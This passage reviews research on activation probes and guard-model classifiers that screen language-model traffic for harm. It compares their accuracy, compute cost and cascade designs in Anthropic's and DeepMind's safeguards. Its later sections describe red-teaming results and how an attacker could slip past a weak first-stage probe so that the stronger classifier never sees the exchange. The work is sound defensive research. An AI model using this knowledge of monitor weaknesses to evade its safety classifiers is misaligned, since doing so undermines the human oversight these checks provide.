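Macro-F1 averages the F1 for harmful texts with the F1 for harmless ones. Both scores depend on the threshold, and they are usually measured at one where the FPR is much higher than a service could accept. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports a precision of 0.858 and a TPR of 0.814 on the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark. If half of the test texts were harmful, the FPR would be about 13%, or about 130,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges.

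SIREN feeds features from every layer of a language model to an MLP. Jiao and colleagues compared it with guard models built from the same language models. The table shows average macro-F1 (%) over seven benchmarks.

| Language model | SIREN | Guard model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
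| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN trained on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, while the guard models were used as released. Some of its lead therefore comes from having learned how each benchmark defines harm. Linear probes on single layers of Qwen3-4B had the same advantage but reached only about 79%, so SIREN needed its additional layers and capacity to beat the guard model. It also beat the guard models on a benchmark of reasoning written by other language models, which it had not trained on, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8B models.

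Jiao and Anderson show more clearly how much the training data matter. They trained the TACIT detectors on Qwen3-4B's activations to find unsafe runs by AI agents. The table gives macro-F1 (%) over six benchmarks, first with all six in the training data and then with each left out in turn. The guard model in the table, AgentDoG, is the strongest of the three guard models they tested, and its scores change only because the test texts change.

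| Detector | All benchmarks in training | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, linear probe on one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The linear probe's lead fell from 18.4 points to 1.5, while the version with several layers kept a lead of 4.6 points. A guard model was ahead on some benchmarks. With TraceSafe left out, Llama Guard 3 scored 48.2 and the linear probe scored 41.7.

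Jiao and Anderson also fine-tuned the same language model on the same examples, about 5,700 agent runs on average, a step that most comparisons with guard models leave out. Detectors trained on the unchanged model's activations did about as well as full fine-tuning, and a detector trained on the fine-tuned model's activations did better still. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the activations in a useful way that the model's answers did not fully reflect.

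The choice of threshold can make a guard model look much worse than it is. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could recognise violations of written rules such as data protection law. Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 0.158 at its original threshold to 0.804 after they reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs. Their probe, which takes the difference between average activations and needs no gradient training, scored 0.895 with its threshold set the same way.

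That probe had also learned its direction from the same collection of cases. When the researchers left out whole datasets, its average AUROC over eleven of them fell to 0.728, the same as a word-count classifier's. An attacker with full access to the model could also defeat the probe.

In this study, deleting the rule or replacing it with another barely changed the accuracy of the probes or the guard models, even for a guard model that received the rule and usually cited the correct clause. Only a model that reasoned step by step used the rule properly. A prompted model that reasons may therefore be necessary where a policy changes often or where the same text is allowed in one setting and forbidden in another.

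Two other results are harder to interpret. Khatri and colleagues trained an MLP probe with 12.6 million parameters on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 was higher than WildGuard's on AEGIS 2.0 (83.5% against 81.9%) and lower on BeaverTails (82.7% against 84.4%). They took the guard models' scores from other papers and trained neither a linear probe nor a fine-tuned classifier on their data, so the results don't show how much the probe's size helped. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that probes on an unchanged Llama-3.2-3B beat several guard models on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

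### The probe's capacity or the model's size?

A probe's strength comes mostly from the language model that computes its input. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues has 16,384 weights, yet it beat fine-tuned models with about a billion trainable weights. Its input came from a 70-billion-parameter model that had already processed the text.

Probes on larger models did better in that study, but the gain shrank with size. Average AUROC rose by 0.026 between the 8B and 27B models and by only 0.003 between the 27B and 70B models. The 27B model also belongs to a different family, so size may not be the only cause. SIREN's scores varied by only 1.1 points across models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

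The studies may have reached different results because they used different tests. SIREN was tested mostly on texts from the same sources as its training data, where even a small model's activations may contain enough information. McKenzie and colleagues tested on unfamiliar datasets, where a larger model's greater ability to interpret text could matter more. This would also fit the explanation Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give for why their retrained layers did much better on unfamiliar prompts than their validation loss suggested.

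A detector's capacity limits how much of the model's information it can use. In Anthropic's 2025 study, a linear probe on the largest model performed as well as a model costing 2% to 9% as much, while a trained final layer on the largest model matched one costing 25% as much. Fine-tuning the full model worked better still. In the agent study by Jiao and Anderson, simple detectors matched full fine-tuning, perhaps because 5,700 examples were too few for fine-tuning to show an advantage.

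No study in this group varied model size and detector expressiveness together. A direct test would train a linear probe, an attention probe with an MLP, a retrained final layer and a fully fine-tuned classifier for each of three sizes of one model family, using the same examples and an unfamiliar test set. If the performance gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning grew with model size, developers of large models would have the most to gain from more expressive detectors.

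## What do richer probes cost, and what does a second-stage classifier change?

An MLP probe needs about 100 times as much computation as a linear probe on the same layer, but still thousands of times less than a small language model. Storing activations for training and rebuilding the probe whenever the guarded model changes usually take more resources than running the probe. A second-stage classifier reduces the need for an expressive probe, because the probe only has to send it nearly all harmful exchanges while keeping the share of harmless ones it sends to a few per cent. The second stage then helps make the final decision.

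### Operations per token

A probe needs about two operations per token for each weight it applies, one multiplication and one addition. Using this rule, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation. By the same rule, an external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

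*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a Google guide to the model, lists a larger configuration, with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per activation, which gives 2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000 operations for the probe. The correction hardly matters, because the external classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many.

The table extends the count to other detectors on Gemma 3 27B. The 10-head attention probe is the design of Kramár and colleagues.

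| Detector | Operations per token | Share of a 4-billion-parameter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 layer | 10,800 | 0.0001% |
| Attention, 1 head, 1 layer | 21,500 | 0.0003% |
| Linear, all 62 layers | 667,000 | 0.008% |
| MLP, 100 hidden units, 1 layer | 1.08 million | 0.013% |
| Attention, 10 heads after an MLP, 1 layer | 1.10 million | 0.014% |
| MLP, 100 hidden units, all 62 layers | 67 million | 0.8% |
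| Retrained final layer | 826 million | 10% |
| External classifier, 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 100% |

The one-layer MLP takes 1.6 times as much compute as a linear probe on all layers. Running it over 7,400 tokens takes about as many operations as the external classifier needs for one token. The 10 attention heads add almost no compute to the MLP. Greater expressiveness adds noticeable compute only when a probe combines a hidden layer with a wide span, and even then the probe uses less than 1% as much compute as the small classifier.

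Operation counts leave out the work of moving activations, but a probe on many layers doesn't have to hold them all at once. A linear probe can add each layer's contribution to a running total as the model computes that layer. An MLP on all layers with 100 hidden units can do the same with one running total per unit.

### Storing activations for training

Simple and expressive probes differ more in training. Suppose a developer has 70,000 training texts of 500 tokens each and stores Gemma 3 27B's activations at two bytes per number.

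| What the developer stores | One layer | All 62 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One average per text | 0.75 GB | 47 GB |
| Every token | 376 GB | 23 TB |

An attention probe, or an MLP probe that scores each token separately, needs 500 times as much storage as a mean-pooled linear probe, which needs only the averaged activations.

Developers can avoid storing activations by recomputing them during training, but the two companies' researchers give opposite advice on this. Kramár and colleagues, who use one layer, recommend saving activations to disk. They run the language model once on specialised processors, then train probes on a much smaller machine and evaluate them on ordinary processors. This lets them try new designs quickly. Their training method also passes over the data 1,000 times, so if they recomputed activations, they would have to run Gemini on every text 1,000 times.

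Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probes use all layers, found that moving activations out of the processors' fast memory took far longer than recomputing them. They also train several probe variants at once on the same fresh activations, so the variants share each run of the language model. Very long training texts make both storing and recomputing activations harder, and they increased Google's training cost 22-fold.

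### Scoring a text while the model writes it

When a safeguard scores an answer token by token, an attention probe can work from running totals instead of returning to earlier tokens. In the version that Kramár and colleagues derive, the system stores two numbers for each head, the current weighted average *A* and the sum *Z* of the exponentials so far. When a token arrives with attention logit *s* and value *v*, the system computes

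*Z*′ = *Z* + exp(*s*)

*β* = exp(*s*) / *Z*′

*A*′ = *A* + *β* (*v* − *A*)

The number *β* is the new token's share of the total weight, so the score moves that fraction of the way towards that token's value.

In the earlier example of a short harmful passage, each harmless token had a logit of 0 and a value of −1. After 980 of them, *Z* is 980 and *A* is −1. The first harmful token, with a logit of 4 and a value of +5, raises *Z* to 1,034.6 and gets a *β* of 0.053, so *A* rises to −0.68. After 20 such tokens, *A* is +2.2, which matches the result of computing all the weights from scratch.

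In practice the system stores the logarithm of *Z*, because a single logit of 100 would produce a number too large for the usual 32-bit format. If *m* is the larger of ln *Z* and *s*, the update is

ln *Z*′ = *m* + ln(exp(ln *Z* − *m*) + exp(*s* − *m*))

One of the two exponents is always zero and the other is negative, so neither exponential can overflow.

A 10-head attention probe stores 20 numbers per conversation, regardless of its length. The rolling attention probe also stores data on its last 10 tokens and the highest window average so far. Probes with several layers of attention, such as the axial probe in the FIBS study, would have to keep vectors for all earlier tokens, so their memory use would grow with the length of the text.

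As with max pooling, each new score is another chance for a false alarm. A developer who wants to stop answers partway should therefore set the threshold using the highest score a harmless text reaches, not its final score. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on inputs and did not study stopping an answer partway.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that suffix probes and retrained layers may delay the start of an answer, because the guarded model has to process an extra question. A small external classifier can read the prompt in parallel, so it need not delay the answer. Once the model is writing, probes are faster because they produce scores alongside the new tokens, while a separate classifier lags by at least one pass through its own layers.

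### When the guarded model changes

An external classifier works on text, so a developer can keep it when the guarded model changes, whereas a probe has to be retrained. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in their production system used Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The external classifier was based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in both cases.

To replace a probe when the model changes, the developer has to run the new model over the training texts, fit the probe and reset its threshold. Fitting a linear probe is quick, but for designs that are sensitive to the random seed, the developer also has to repeat the seed selection, which took 100 training runs per design in Google's study. Shire and Kim's tests of linear probes showed that even a small model update requires a new threshold.

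Testing a new probe can take more work than training it. During red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can let attackers get past a good classifier, so they recommend testing the whole system end to end. Probe code runs inside the system that serves the guarded model, and a more complicated probe adds more code to test there.

### The cost of a cascade

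A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every exchange and a more expensive one on the exchanges that the first one escalates. Its average cost per exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the escalated share. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate *f* from harmless exchanges alone, because harmful ones make up a negligible share of traffic. The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. If they are longer, *f* should be their share of all tokens.

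The first cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built used two external classifiers. The first stage was about one third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this compute because it reads every exchange, and the researchers report the same share. They then replaced it with a linear probe that escalated 5.5% of traffic. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the total falls to about 0.055, one eighth of what it was. The paper also reports an eightfold reduction.

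A more expressive probe could reduce total compute further by escalating fewer harmless exchanges. In the Gemma example, with the 4-billion-parameter classifier as the second stage, the one-layer MLP uses about 0.00013 units more compute than the one-layer linear probe. Avoiding about 130 escalations per million exchanges would offset that. But the MLP could save at most the 0.055 units used by the linear probe's escalations, and the linear probe already saves about 95% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

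A retrained final layer would use 0.10 units of compute by itself, more than all the escalations after the linear probe, so only better detection could justify it. The result is different when the second stage is very large, as in Anthropic's 2025 study, where it was as large as the guarded model. There, either a retrained layer or a probe with EMA pooling cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

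### Anthropic's production system

In the production system, the linear probe scores each exchange continuously as the model writes. If the score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Only this combined score can lead to a refusal. At the rates from the shadow deployment, the probe would escalate 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the system would refuse about 500 of those, or about 1 in 110.

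Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this system with three predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous target questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
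| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are well supported. The production system uses 3.5% of the compute of the separate input and output classifiers, and one fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Part of the fortyfold reduction came from newer models and software improvements, which cut the second-stage classifier's compute to about a third even without a cascade. Anthropic estimates the system's total overhead at about 1% of compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

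The paper also reports that combining a probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier gave a 100-fold saving on the fixed set of red-teaming exchanges. That would mean escalating about 1% of exchanges. At the 5.5% escalation rate measured in production, the saving compared with running the classifier on every exchange is about 18-fold.

The evidence that the probe made the system harder to attack is weaker, because it rests on one vulnerability. If vulnerabilities had turned up at the same rate as in the earlier two-classifier cascade, red-teamers would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the separate input and output classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one person may make thousands. The results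 suggest that replacing the small external classifier with a probe didn't make the system much easier to attack.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no red-teamer got the production system to answer all eight questions in detail. No one did so with the earlier cascade during its bounty programme either, but expert testers outside the programme later succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme with no successful attack is therefore limited evidence of what a determined expert could do.

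### DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues built a different kind of cascade, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted as a classifier.

To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every input to Flash. They then move inputs to the probe from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. The error can fall at first, because the probe is right about some inputs that Flash gets wrong. It eventually rises as the probe takes on inputs with less decisive scores.

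Deferring about 8% of inputs to Flash gave the lowest error, beating both the probe and Flash alone. If that 8% were a random sample, the cascade's error would be about 2.6%, between the probe's 2.64% and Flash's 2.04%. The improvement therefore depends on sending Flash the inputs where the probe is most likely to be wrong.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% error bars are wide, mainly because results vary with the probe's training seed, and at most settings they overlap with those of the other methods. The researchers also plotted the results by sweeping thresholds on the test data, which may make the best point look slightly better than it is. They don't consider this a problem because the sweep changes only one parameter.

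The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of inputs that Flash has to judge. The main text gives 8%, while an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The paper also reports that a cascade with one fiftieth of Flash's inference cost has a lower error than Flash, which would fit a deferral rate of about 2%, perhaps at another point on the curve. At any of these rates, the cascade would be at least 12 times cheaper than running Flash on every input. Replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a worse result at every cost, even with Pro's reasoning counted as free.

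### Probes in deployed products

Developers publish little about the probes they use in products. Kramár and colleagues don't say which design Google uses for the probes that detect cyber misuse in Gemini. The probe they selected has an MLP and 10 attention heads, but the deployed ones may differ.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Opus 5's cyber safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities at all access levels. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the cyber safeguards consist of a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language-model classifier that checks the conversations the probe escalates. This account is second-hand, and its description fits either a linear probe or a richer one.

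Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, report that OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to determine whether content is about biology, then a more compute-intensive system to judge the exchange. Anthropic's probe instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. Of these systems, only Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a first-stage probe whose form is published, and it is linear.

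### How much expressiveness a first stage needs

A probe that blocks exchanges on its own needs a very low FPR, but a first stage can tolerate a much higher one because most of its false alarms lead only to a little extra computation. Anthropic compares escalation to referring a request to a manager instead of declining it.

An invented example shows how this changes the value of a better probe. Suppose a linear probe and a richer probe both produce scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, for harmless and harmful texts alike. Harmless texts average 0 on both probes, while harmful texts average 3.5 on the linear probe and 4 on the richer one. The probes would then catch the following shares of harmful texts.

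| Probe | Blocking alone, TPR at 0.1% FPR | As first stage, TPR at 5.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66% | 97% |
| Richer | 82% | 99% |

The richer probe catches 16 more of every 100 harmful texts than the linear probe when used alone, but only two more as a first stage. If the second stage catches 95% of the harmful texts it sees, the cascade catches about 92% of harmful texts with the linear probe and 94% with the richer one. The developer could also close most of that gap by lowering the linear probe's threshold and sending more texts to the second stage.

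DeepMind's cascade relies more on the probe than Anthropic's design does. The probe blocks inputs above the upper threshold without the second stage, so it needs a very low FPR there, and it must miss very little below the lower threshold. A more expressive probe could help at both thresholds. In Anthropic's design, the second stage contributes to every refusal, so a linear probe may be enough.

The tolerable FPR also depends on the traffic. In general chat, a first stage that flags legitimate science would do little harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, the lowest false-alarm rate on legitimate science was 69% for probes trained on general requests. If a probe escalated 69% of exchanges in a service used mainly by biologists, the cascade would use 0.69 units instead of 0.055, and many users would wait for the second stage. A probe that can tell legitimate science from harmful requests would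 be much more useful there.

### Harmful inputs that the first stage misses

The main objection to a cascade is that the second stage never receives what the first stage misses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who makes the weaker first classifier confident that a prompt is harmless also gets past the stronger one, so a small loss of first-stage quality on ordinary test data could give an attacker a large advantage. Combining the two scores, as Anthropic does, can't help with these inputs, because only escalated exchanges get a second score.

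Developers can reduce the risk by setting a low threshold for the first stage. For their cascade of two external classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. Their probe also scores the exchange throughout the answer, so a request that looks harmless at first can still trigger an escalation once harmful content appears.

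The probe's remaining misses are hard to measure in production. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and the probe misses three of them. Sending a random 1% of the unescalated exchanges to the second stage would increase the cascade's compute by about a sixth, but would have a 3% chance of including any of the three. Developers have to look for misses by having people deliberately try to get harmful exchanges past the probe.

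Researchers disagree about whether a probe is a good first stage when attackers try to evade it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its outputs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had cautioned that a probe might do worse than a separate classifier, partly because it is built into the model under attack. Red-teaming of the production system is the most direct evidence and supports Anthropic's view, but it tested both stages together, so it doesn't show how often attackers got past the probe alone.

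Because probes take so little compute, a developer could also run two as the first stage and escalate any exchange that either one flags. An attacker would then have to get past both. If each probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and they never flagged the same exchange, the cascade would use about 0.11 units of compute, a quarter of the 0.43 used by the cascade of two external classifiers. The second probe would add little protection if both missed the same inputs, so it should differ from the first in its span, pooling or training data.
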